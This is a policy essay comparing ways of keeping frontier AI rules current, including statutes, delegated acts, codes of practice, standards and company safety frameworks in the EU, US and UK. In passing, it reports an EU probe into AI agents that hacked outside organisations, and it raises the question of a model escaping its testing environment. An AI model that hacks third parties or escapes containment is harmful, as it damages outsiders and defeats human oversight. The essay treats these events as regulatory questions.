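Emborg favoured the wider version because it would avoid the "cumbersome" legislative procedure more often, and suggested that timelier rules might even strengthen the law's legitimacy by producing better results. One objection was that a list that was easier to change would create uncertainty and discourage investment. Emborg replied that Europe, including the Commission, was investing heavily in AI. That reply is weak, because public funding doesn't reduce developers' uncertainty about what the law will require next year.

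In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could make binding rules by notice and comment. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, said that "Congress must ensure our regulatory framework keeps pace without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

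The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, their documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Those requirements would then be reviewed at least once a year. This fairly demanding timetable fits the argument for delegation well.

The FRONTIER Act's provision on the compute threshold fits the case for delegation badly. The Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, but it allows the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold. As algorithms improve, an official would need to lower it to keep a dangerous capability covered. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this restriction and also predicts that the new office will be underpowered.

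The bill requires a review of the threshold only every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. In two years, the compute needed for a given capability falls 36-fold if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and ninefold if it improves threefold a year. A power to raise the threshold would help with the complaint that the law covers too many ordinary developers, but it would not cover models that become dangerous below the threshold. The bill's emergency orders would not cover those models either, because, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they apply to frontier models, which are by definition above the threshold.

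Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a different design, with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. A duty of care is a broad obligation to act with reasonable caution, so it would go out of date slowly, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as careful for a particular model.

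### Testing the premises

All four premises are empirical claims, and the one about speed is the easiest to test. Researchers can compare how long legislatures take to amend statutes with how long agencies take to update rules on similar subjects. The comparison must include drafting and consultation, since an agency that adopts a rule in three months may have spent two years preparing it. Even if agencies are faster, their rules could still be too slow for AI.

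Past attempts to change a single number in a statute or regulation are useful evidence for whether amending a law reopens the political bargain behind it. Delegation offers less than its supporters think if legislatures often pass narrow amendments without reopening other disputes, or if agencies' changes regularly provoke vetoes, lawsuits or political intervention.

Errors of detail are the hardest to compare between agencies and legislatures. Agencies tend to receive the most technical questions, so they could make more mistakes than legislators even if they are better at the work. A fair test would check similar thresholds set by each against what models could later do. AI regulation has few such comparable thresholds so far.

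The claim about reluctant firms can be tested where a binding rule followed a voluntary commitment, by checking whether firms that had refused to sign, or had signed but done little, changed their conduct once the rule applied. If every developer of a dangerous model had already complied voluntarily, making the requirements binding would have added little, at least until one of them decided to stop complying.

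Measurements of this kind cannot settle whether an unelected official should decide which developers bear the cost of a rule or how much risk the public should accept. A person could agree with all four premises and still want elected representatives to make those choices.

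## The case for keeping important choices in legislation

On 24 November 2021, two committees of the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected upper chamber, argued that Parliament was losing too many important choices to ministers. They were writing about British law in general after Brexit and the pandemic, not AI. They objected mainly to skeleton bills, which contain little policy and let ministers decide it later through secondary rules. In *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee argued that "the principal aspects of policy should be on the face of a bill", and that ministers should get power only over detailed implementation.

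Neither committee wanted to end delegation. The first wrote in 1993 that Parliament would face "impossible burdens" if every change of detail needed new legislation. In *Government by Diktat* (2021), the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee accepted that lawmaking would be too slow without delegated powers, but warned that passing a bill with too little in it amounts to signing a "legislative blank cheque". A third Lords committee had already called it "constitutionally objectionable" for ministers to take broad powers to determine policy as well as implement it, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Constitution Committee raises concern over increased use of delegated powers*. The committees therefore disagree with supporters of delegation mostly about which choices count as detail.

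### Choices that look technical

Whoever sets a compute threshold decides which developers must pay for evaluations and which dangerous models are exempt. The threshold looks like a detail because it is a number and few people understand it.

The tolerable level of risk is a clearer case. Suppose a rule lets a developer run a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the rule allows only a one-in-a-million chance, the expected toll falls to one. Engineers may be able to estimate these probabilities, but they aren't trained to judge which of the two the public should accept, or how much it should give up for the safer one.

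Some revisions mostly implement a choice lawmakers have already made. If a legislature decides that the law should cover every model as capable as the best of 2024, an official who lowers the threshold as algorithms improve is carrying out that decision, but one who covers only models twice as capable is making a new one. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Ho and colleagues' range for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency runs from 1 to 50, so an official could defend very different thresholds as mere updates.

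British lawyers would call the European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold a Henry VIII power, because it lets the executive change the text of a law. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee accepted that such powers are sometimes justified, but not when ministers take them "just in case". It also wanted a presumption that both Houses must approve any rule made under such a power. The EU's safeguard is weaker in this respect, since a delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

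Much can depend on a choice that officials describe as technical. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), for example, proposed amending the AI Act to delay the duties on high-risk systems. The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and prepared no impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It expected the whole package to save €297 million to €433 million.

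But the starting date also determines which systems the duties cover. A high-risk system that is on the market before that date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) also exempts later units of the same model if a single unit was sold in time. Each month of delay lets more systems onto the market that may never have to meet the requirements, which saves businesses money but leaves the people those systems misjudge without the protection.

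In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), the American law professor David Schoenbrod argued that legislators have a motive to delegate because they can take credit for a popular goal and let an agency take the blame for the costs of reaching it. In AI, they could vote for safety in general without saying how much risk is acceptable or which companies should pay.

If legislators voted on the threshold itself, their choice would be on record, although voters might not learn much from it, since members usually vote on a whole bill. A parliamentary vote also isn't always an independent check on the executive. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee quoted Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the UK government's legal service, who said that ministers with a large majority can usually get the powers they ask for. Such ministers could presumably get the threshold they want too.

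### Rules that outlast a government

A regulator can usually repeal a rule by the same procedure it used to make it, so a new administration can undo much of what the last one required, while repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. The difference matters to developers, who plan large training runs well in advance, and to the public, who may rely on a protection for longer than one government lasts.

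The Digital Omnibus shows how legislation can give companies certainty. The European Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other support tools were available. Companies would have struggled to plan for that because they didn't know when the standards would be ready. The European Parliament and Council of the EU instead wrote fixed dates into the law. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act itself, sixteen months later than before, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, a year later than before.

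The same episode also weakens the argument, because it shows that a legislature under pressure can change a statute at short notice, although a statute is harder to change than a rule. The original dates were also in legislation, and a company that had relied on them would have prepared for 2 August 2026. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, notes that the new dates became official "at the very last minute". Developers who had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

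If a compute threshold is set in legislation, a hostile administration cannot weaken it, but a conscientious regulator also cannot correct it when the number is wrong. Legal certainty is therefore a much stronger reason to put bans and general duties in legislation than to put a compute threshold there.

### The power to loosen a rule

A regulator that can tighten safety requirements as models become more dangerous can usually relax them too, with less public attention than a bill would attract. According to the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, Parliament never debates most secondary rules, and each House debates the others only once. By contrast, members of both Houses go through a bill line by line and can amend it.

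The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission a power of this kind. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit some of the AI Act's duties for AI in certain products, where other EU safety laws give equivalent or better protection. These laws cover medical devices, among other products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU added the condition that the overall level of protection must not fall. This condition limits the Commission's power, but the Commission will make the first judgment about whether two sets of technical requirements are equivalent, and few people outside the industries concerned are likely to check it.

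The FRONTIER Act would go further, since its power over the compute threshold allows only increases. If one administration raised the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, a later one that disagreed would apparently need a new Act of Congress to lower it.

Legislatures also loosen rules. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, and companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it. But Parliament passed the law in a public vote, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports, so voters can hold members to account for it.

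Legislators can also take powers back. The Digital Omnibus removed three of the Commission's powers to make implementing acts, including the one for approving codes of practice, because they were not strictly necessary.

Stating principles may not stop governments from seeking broad powers. Baroness Evans of Bowes Park, then Leader of the House of Lords, told peers that the government had put the committee's principles into its guidance on drafting bills, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. But in May 2022 the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee reported further examples of ministers sidelining parliamentary scrutiny (UK Parliament, *What next?*, 2022).

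### How quickly the EU amended the AI Act

All three arguments would matter less if legislatures were always too slow for AI. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee rejected the claim that Parliament cannot respond quickly to emergencies, citing Brexit and the pandemic. These are poor examples, because much of the speed came from the secondary rules that the two committees objected to. The Digital Omnibus is better evidence that legislatures can act quickly, since it went through the EU's full legislative procedure.

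The table shows its timetable. Most of the dates come from the law and the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). The date of the provisional agreement comes from Agence Europe, and the dates of publication and entry into force come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
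| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its first amendments | 127 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | 169 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreed text | 209 |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves it | 222 |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the law | 231 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal | 247 |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force | 250 |
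| 2 August 2026 | Original start of duties for listed high-risk uses | 256 |

The AI Act took about 39 months from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, nearly five times as long as the Omnibus. Some secondary rules have also taken longer than the Omnibus. The EU's standard on subcontracting by financial firms took 370 days from finished draft to entry into force, 120 days more.

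Including preparation, the Omnibus took between fifteen and sixteen months from the earliest consultation that the European Commission lists, which opened on 9 April 2025. The subcontracting standard took 31 months from the mandate. These cases show that legislation isn't always slower, but one law and one standard can't establish which route is usually faster.

### Why the Omnibus was fast

The deadline of 2 August 2026 probably explains much of the speed. If Parliament and Council had not acted by then, the high-risk duties would have begun to apply before the supporting standards were ready. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the list of product laws, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the pressure to finish quickly after that. The final law's preamble cites the Act's "imminent general application" as the reason for bringing the Omnibus into force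 urgently, on the third day after publication.

The deadline was one cause. Another was EU leaders' call for simpler rules, to which the Commission responded by proposing ten packages of this kind from February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Postponing duties is also easier than designing them, which for the AI Act required legislators to decide what counts as high risk and what developers must do about it.

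The new ban on "nudification" is harder to explain by the deadline. It prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission's summary of its November proposal did not include such a ban. Legislators added it after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, so they responded to a new use of AI within months.

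They also wrote the ban so that it should go out of date slowly. A system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is illegal even if its developer did not intend it for this purpose. Under the preamble, adequate safeguards are those that match the state of the art and demonstrably work. As filters improve, the law can therefore require more of developers without an amendment. For some requirements, this approach is a viable alternative to delegation, although it gives developers less certainty about what they must do than a specific rule would.

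### What legislatures seldom revisit

Supporters of delegation can accept all of this and reply that legislatures act fast on politically salient matters. A scandal about sexual images or a deadline that worries thousands of companies gets legislators' attention, but an outdated compute threshold does not. The Digital Omnibus made 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act and did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, which was by then about two years old. Parliament and Council had already given the Commission the job of updating that number, which weakens this evidence. Still, the law they passed so quickly mainly changed when the rules apply. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that Brussels had only bought more time.

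Departments use secondary rules partly because legislators' time is scarce. Tamara Finkelstein, a senior British civil servant, told the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee that departments always consider this route where the power exists, because there is little room for significant bills.

The difference between the two routes is therefore small for one update and large for many. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when proposed would be wrong by a factor of about 3.4 after the 250 days that the Omnibus took, and by about 2.4 after the six months that an EU technical standard takes. But a threshold like this needs revision at least once a year, and a legislature seems very unlikely to pass a bill as quickly as the Omnibus every year just to change one number.

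The Lords committees' principle also fits AI imperfectly. Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, who led the UK government's bill drafters, explained that ministers sometimes bring a bill forward before they can work out the detailed policy. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee replied that such a bill "must always be premature". That criticism is fair when a department hasn't done its work, but less so when nobody yet knows how to test a model for a dangerous ability, because waiting for the detail would leave the public with no rule. A legislature in that position can still decide which harms the law should prevent and how much risk is acceptable, and delegate only the method of testing.

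A legislature could set an expiry date for each number it wants to keep in legislation, so that it has to vote again. The August 2026 deadline had a similar effect, but it also shows the risk of this approach, since Parliament and Council mainly responded by postponing it.

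## The case for codes, standards and company frameworks

Supporters of a third approach doubt that even secondary rulemaking is fast enough. An EU technical standard usually takes at least six more months after its drafters finish it, and the one on subcontracting took 31 months from the mandate. If that is too slow for AI, the law could state a broad duty, such as the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and leave the details to documents that can change without official rulemaking.

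*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases, which set out the reasons and evidence for thinking that a particular system, used in a particular way, is safe enough. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator or the company's board relies on it to decide whether to go ahead. In the paper's sketch, the objective is a yearly chance of less than one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths, and the developer chooses how to show that the system meets it. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. Once the model passes that margin, the developer must prepare a new case, so an old assessment lapses without anybody amending a rule.

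Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and that some critics think they give a false sense of assurance. Someone also has to choose the figure of one in ten million, and a legislature has a good claim to do so.

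### Four ways to supply the detail

The table compares four instruments that could supply the detail under a broad legal duty. The first three already exist for AI.

| Instrument | Who writes the detail | How it changes | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | The AI Office reviews it at least every two years, and companies decide whether to sign a new version | Signing is voluntary, but following the code helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
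| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The standards bodies revise it, and the Commission publishes the new reference | Following it creates a presumption of compliance |
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | The company | The company rewrites it and publishes material changes with its reasons | The company must follow its own text |
| Licensed private regulator (a proposal) | Private firms that compete for clients | The private regulator revises its requirements, and the government can withdraw its licence | The company must hire a licensed regulator and meet its requirements |

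### A code written in a year

The EU began work on its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2024, with thirteen independent experts leading the drafting. According to the European Commission, over 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere contributed, and the experts handled more than 1,600 written submissions. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code went through three drafts and missed its expected date of May 2025. It appeared on 10 July 2025, about a year after work began. The Digital Omnibus, a full legislative amendment, went from proposal to entry into force in less time.

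The threat of a binding rule may have helped get the code finished on time. The AI Act as adopted in 2024, quoted by Taylor Wessing (2025), let the Commission write common rules by implementing act if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The experts finished the code 23 days before that date.

The code's safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is for developers of models with systemic risk. It relies more on general terms than on technical numbers. For example, signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations, so the commitment gets stricter as methods improve.

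Each signatory also writes its own safety framework, which must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria, with a safety margin.

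Most of the updating should happen in these frameworks. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate. Those grounds could include a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities. The company records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. A developer that discovers a new capability could change its tests within weeks, and the regulator would see the new text within days, which is much faster than any EU rulemaking procedure.

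### Interpretation instead of revision

On the day the EU's code for AI came out, the experts responsible for its safety chapter asked for a way to update it, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code for AI* (2025). They wanted reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies could plan. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, for use in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

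The European Commission accepted a maximum of two years between reviews of the code, so the first review is due by July 2027. It had not revised the code by September 2026, when its page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still offered the July 2025 text.

A revision of the code would not automatically apply to the companies that signed the first version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and they can withdraw at any time. An emergency update that tightened the code would therefore apply at first only to companies that agreed to it, unless they had accepted a different procedure in advance. The Commission has said that it may propose a more streamlined process, which could fill this gap.

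The experts wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 developers, but estimates suggested that within a few years hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Revising the code could not solve this problem, and the experts asked the Commission to update the threshold, among other remedies. Changing the threshold requires a delegated act, so the code still depends on secondary rulemaking to determine which companies need it.

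In the meantime, the AI Office and the companies have been working out how to apply the existing text, partly in a Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to make application of the code consistent. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how developers should forecast when their models will reach a new tier of risk. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission was also considering industry-wide forecasts of trends such as algorithmic efficiency. The taskforce also discussed how to test whether models manipulate people, both in chatbots and in systems that act on a user's behalf.

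The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring how people use a model after its release, and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In October the European Commission published a longer interpretation, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It analyses the code's commitment on who inside a company must own, monitor and check risks, and turns this commitment into a checklist.

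This kind of work can keep a broadly worded code usable for some time. It helps most where the text is vague. If the text is wrong or omits an unforeseen risk, the AI Office still needs a revision and companies willing to sign it.

### Standards that held up the law

Harmonised standards have a much worse record. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It appeared that month, 41 months after the Commission's request, which is ten months longer than the financial rule on subcontracting took from its mandate. The other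 standards were still in development.

In principle, a developer can comply with the AI Act without a standard, because the requirements are in the law and a standard is only one way to meet them. But standards were supposed to spare the legislature from dealing with technical detail, and their delay helped lead it to reopen the Act and postpone it. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason why compliance was a heavier burden than expected.

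The difference from the code may come from who controls the text. A small group of experts could settle disagreements about the code themselves. Companies have seats on standards committees, which work by consensus, and Schuett and colleagues had warned that this can be slow. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the Commission asked for a whole set of standards, some on subjects where engineers had little earlier work to draw on.

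Standards can also be slow to change once they exist. European standards normally come up for review within five years, and a revised version creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. That pace may be good enough for a quality management system, but it would be far too slow for a test of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

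The Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. It describes the code as a comparable tool for compliance, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. A company can use its adherence to the code as evidence that it has met its duties, but this protects it less than a presumption would.

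### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text with a justification. The law sets a separate procedure for updating its definitions.

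A company can therefore update its safety requirements as quickly as its managers can agree on them. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety that the framework must reach. Company lawyers may therefore advise developers to promise little, since breaking a strict promise risks a penalty.

A company can also weaken its commitments. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and the organisers cited the decision to drop them, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026).

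One reasonable argument for dropping such a commitment is that if one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the public may soon face the same danger from another company's model, and the most cautious company will have lost its influence over how the technology develops. But this is a reason to bind all developers at once, and it doesn't show that each should decide alone when to lower its standards. No legislature or regulator had to approve Anthropic's change. A company that had put the same commitment in its framework under SB 53 could remove it by publishing the new version and its reasons.

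The EU code puts somewhat more pressure on a company in this position. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer might push ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that at the July taskforce meeting, the AI Office insisted that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Signatories, including Anthropic, have also committed to keep their frameworks at least state of the art, so the AI Office would have grounds to challenge a clearly weaker version.

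That protection depends on what the leading companies do. Academic and government researchers contribute to the state of the art in AI safety, but much of it comes from a few developers. If several of them loosened their frameworks in the same year, the AI Office would find it harder to show that any one of them had fallen behind.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. The government would set the outcomes these firms must achieve. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of the firms, but could choose which. Each private regulator would write its own detailed requirements and check that its clients met them. The government would supervise the regulators instead of the AI companies, and could revoke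 the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

Competition among private regulators would drive the updates. A regulator that found a cheaper or more reliable way to test models could win clients with it, and could start using it without consulting the public or waiting for a parliament. It could also pay engineers more than a government department usually can. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would work on a similar principle.

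Competition could also reward leniency, because regulated companies choose and pay their regulator. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise outcomes. This could work well for frequent, visible failures, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice, because the government can count the cases and compare the clients of different regulators.

Judging private regulators by outcomes works badly for catastrophes. Suppose one regulator lets its clients run a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year, and another holds them to one in a million. The chance of no disaster in ten years is 99.9% under the first and 99.999% under the second. The government would almost certainly see no disasters under either, so it could not tell which regulator was stricter. It would have to judge them by their tests and procedures instead. Officials would then need to know which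 tests were out of date, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

### Where the force comes from

Critics argue that these instruments bind only willing companies unless a statute gives them force. The EU code's list of signatories partly supports this argument. In September 2026 it had 21 names, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list.

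A company that does not sign the code still has to obey the AI Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing is voluntary, but these demands make refusal inconvenient, and the Commission can make them only because the Act's duties are binding.

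The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who acts as a representative of GPAI providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The think tank interface had predicted in *From Code to Compliance* that the code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

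The EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. The code's wording is broad enough to cover such an escape, since signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission has always maintained that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so if the Act does not cover an escape, the Commission probably cannot fine a company for breaking that part of the code. EU financial regulators met the same limit when the Commission rejected their draft on subcontractors for going further than the law allowed.

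Enforcement also depends on whether the regulator can check what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A company can keep its framework up to date without anyone outside knowing whether its staff follow it.

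### The risk of freezing a method

Supporters of codes and frameworks can reply that binding rules would be worse, because nobody knows enough yet to write good ones. Buhl and colleagues describe the methods for AI safety cases as early-stage, and acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A rule that prescribed today's best test could oblige developers to keep running it after better ones appeared. It could also give a company a legal defence when the test missed something. The code's preamble leaves room for companies to find other methods that are at least as safe and more efficient.

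The same uncertainty gives companies wide freedom under a broad duty. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose that these are choices, so the AI Office cannot easily compare companies. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies which to make.

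A binding rule could require that kind of disclosure without prescribing any particular method. Each developer would state which tests it ran, what result would have stopped a release and why it considered the testing sufficient. This requirement should remain useful even after all of today's tests are obsolete, and the disclosures would give a regulator some of the evidence it needs to write more specific rules.

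## How long delegated rules take in finance and in US agencies

Once a regulator has the evidence for more specific rules, it still has to write them and bring them into force. Supporters of delegation expect this to be faster than passing a law. The best records for testing that come from EU finance and US federal agencies, where officials have written delegated rules for decades. However, most researchers have timed new rules, and for AI the time it takes to revise an existing rule matters more.

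### Two waits instead of one

In November 2000, shortly before the Lamfalussy committee published its initial report, Jones (2000) wrote in the newspaper European Voice that the fastest EU banking or securities law so far had taken 25 months to be enacted. The law harmonised how banks calculate market risk, the risk of losing money when market prices move. European banks still lost business to American competitors because of the delay.

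Schaub (2005) concluded in *The Lamfalussy process four years on* that the process had sped up legislation and improved its quality, with more openness and better cooperation between the EU institutions. Schaub also expected Level 2 measures to make later changes easier and faster, but this was a forecast made when the process was only four years old. One suggested improvement was to avoid overly prescriptive Level 2 measures.

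The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), which governs investment firms and trading venues, is the best-known law from those early years. Twenty of its articles called for Level 2 measures. The table shows how long the EU took to write those measures and to replace the directive with MiFID II. The table also includes the subcontracting standard under DORA and two later changes to banks' capital rules.

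| Step | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID: writing the Level 2 rules | Directive adopted, 21 April 2004 | Rules published, 2 September 2006 | 28 months |
| MiFID II: passing the directive | Proposal, 20 October 2011 | Directive adopted, 15 May 2014 | 31 months |
| MiFID II: from adoption to application | 15 May 2014 | 3 January 2018 | 44 months |
| DORA: subcontracting standard | Mandate, 14 December 2022 | Entry into force, 22 July 2025 | 31 months |
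| Capital rules: first postponement | Commission adopts the act, 24 July 2024 | Publication, 31 October 2024 | 99 days |
| Capital rules: second postponement | Commission adopts the act, 12 June 2025 | Publication, 19 September 2025 | 99 days |

MiFID II took six months longer to pass than the 25-month record as of 2000. The comparison is a little unfair, because MiFID II was a large law and is being compared with the fastest case. But it shows that moving the detail into lower-level rules did not guarantee that the framework law would pass quickly.

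The layered process also makes firms wait twice, first for the law and then for the rules under it. For MiFID and DORA, the second wait was more than two years. The 44 months between MiFID II's adoption and its application included time for rulemaking, for member states to write the directive into national law, and for firms to prepare. In total, more than six years passed between the Commission's proposal and the new regime's application.

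MiFID II was also a Level 1 revision. EU securities regulators began consulting on changes to the original directive in April 2010, more than seven and a half years before MiFID II applied. A legislature working at that pace should put into law only what it expects to last a decade. The Digital Omnibus took only 250 days, but it mostly changed dates.

### A power used to postpone

The capital rules for market risk are the clearest case of the EU revising financial requirements quickly through delegated acts. Each revision postponed or weakened the requirements.

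The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against losses on their trading. The Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, agreed new standards in January 2016 and a corrected version in January 2019. The EU made them binding in a law that entered into force in July 2024, and the new requirements were due to apply from January 2025. Parliament and Council expected that other countries might apply the standards later, so they let the Commission postpone the start by up to two years. They also let it change the requirements for up to three years if other countries departed significantly from the standards.

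The Commission used the power in the month the law took effect, postponing the start to January 2026. In June 2025 it moved the date again, to January 2027, which used up the two years. A&O Shearman's *Regulatory Monitoring* (2025) gives 20 September 2025 as the day this second act entered into force, just over three months before banks would otherwise have had to comply.

With no postponements left, the European Commission used its other power and on 4 June 2026 adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which would ease the requirements until the end of 2029. A bank could apply a multiplier to offset any increase in its capital requirement under the new rules. Banks could run some calculations weekly instead of daily. A test of whether a bank's own risk models work would become a monitoring tool, with no direct effect on the capital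 the bank must hold.

The European Commission said each delay was meant to keep European banks on a level footing with foreign ones, especially those in the United States. American regulators had not applied the standards by June 2024, and in March 2026 they published a new proposal with no start date. In 2000, the complaint about slow EU lawmaking was that it lost banks business to American competitors, and about 25 years later the EU was delaying its own rules out of the same fear.

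On speed alone, delegation did well here. The Commission saw that other countries were late and twice changed the date in time, without a new law. Most of each 99-day wait was probably the period in which Parliament and Council could object. But changing a date is one of the simplest amendments possible, and the 99 days don't include preparation. The 2026 act, which changed the substance, took about seven months from the start of public consultation to adoption, and Parliament and Council then had to review it.

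The case is less encouraging for safety. Supervisors identified the weakness in 2008 and agreed on a remedy in 2016, but the EU's softened, binding version will start no earlier than 2027. A regulator with a similar power over AI requirements would face the same argument for delay whenever a country with strong AI companies had no comparable rules.

### The 115 frozen acts

In the 2019 to 2024 legislative term, EU financial laws gave the Commission about 430 mandates for Level 2 measures. In a letter dated 1 October 2025, the Commission told the supervisory authorities that 115 of these, just over a quarter, were not essential and that it would not adopt them before 1 October 2027.

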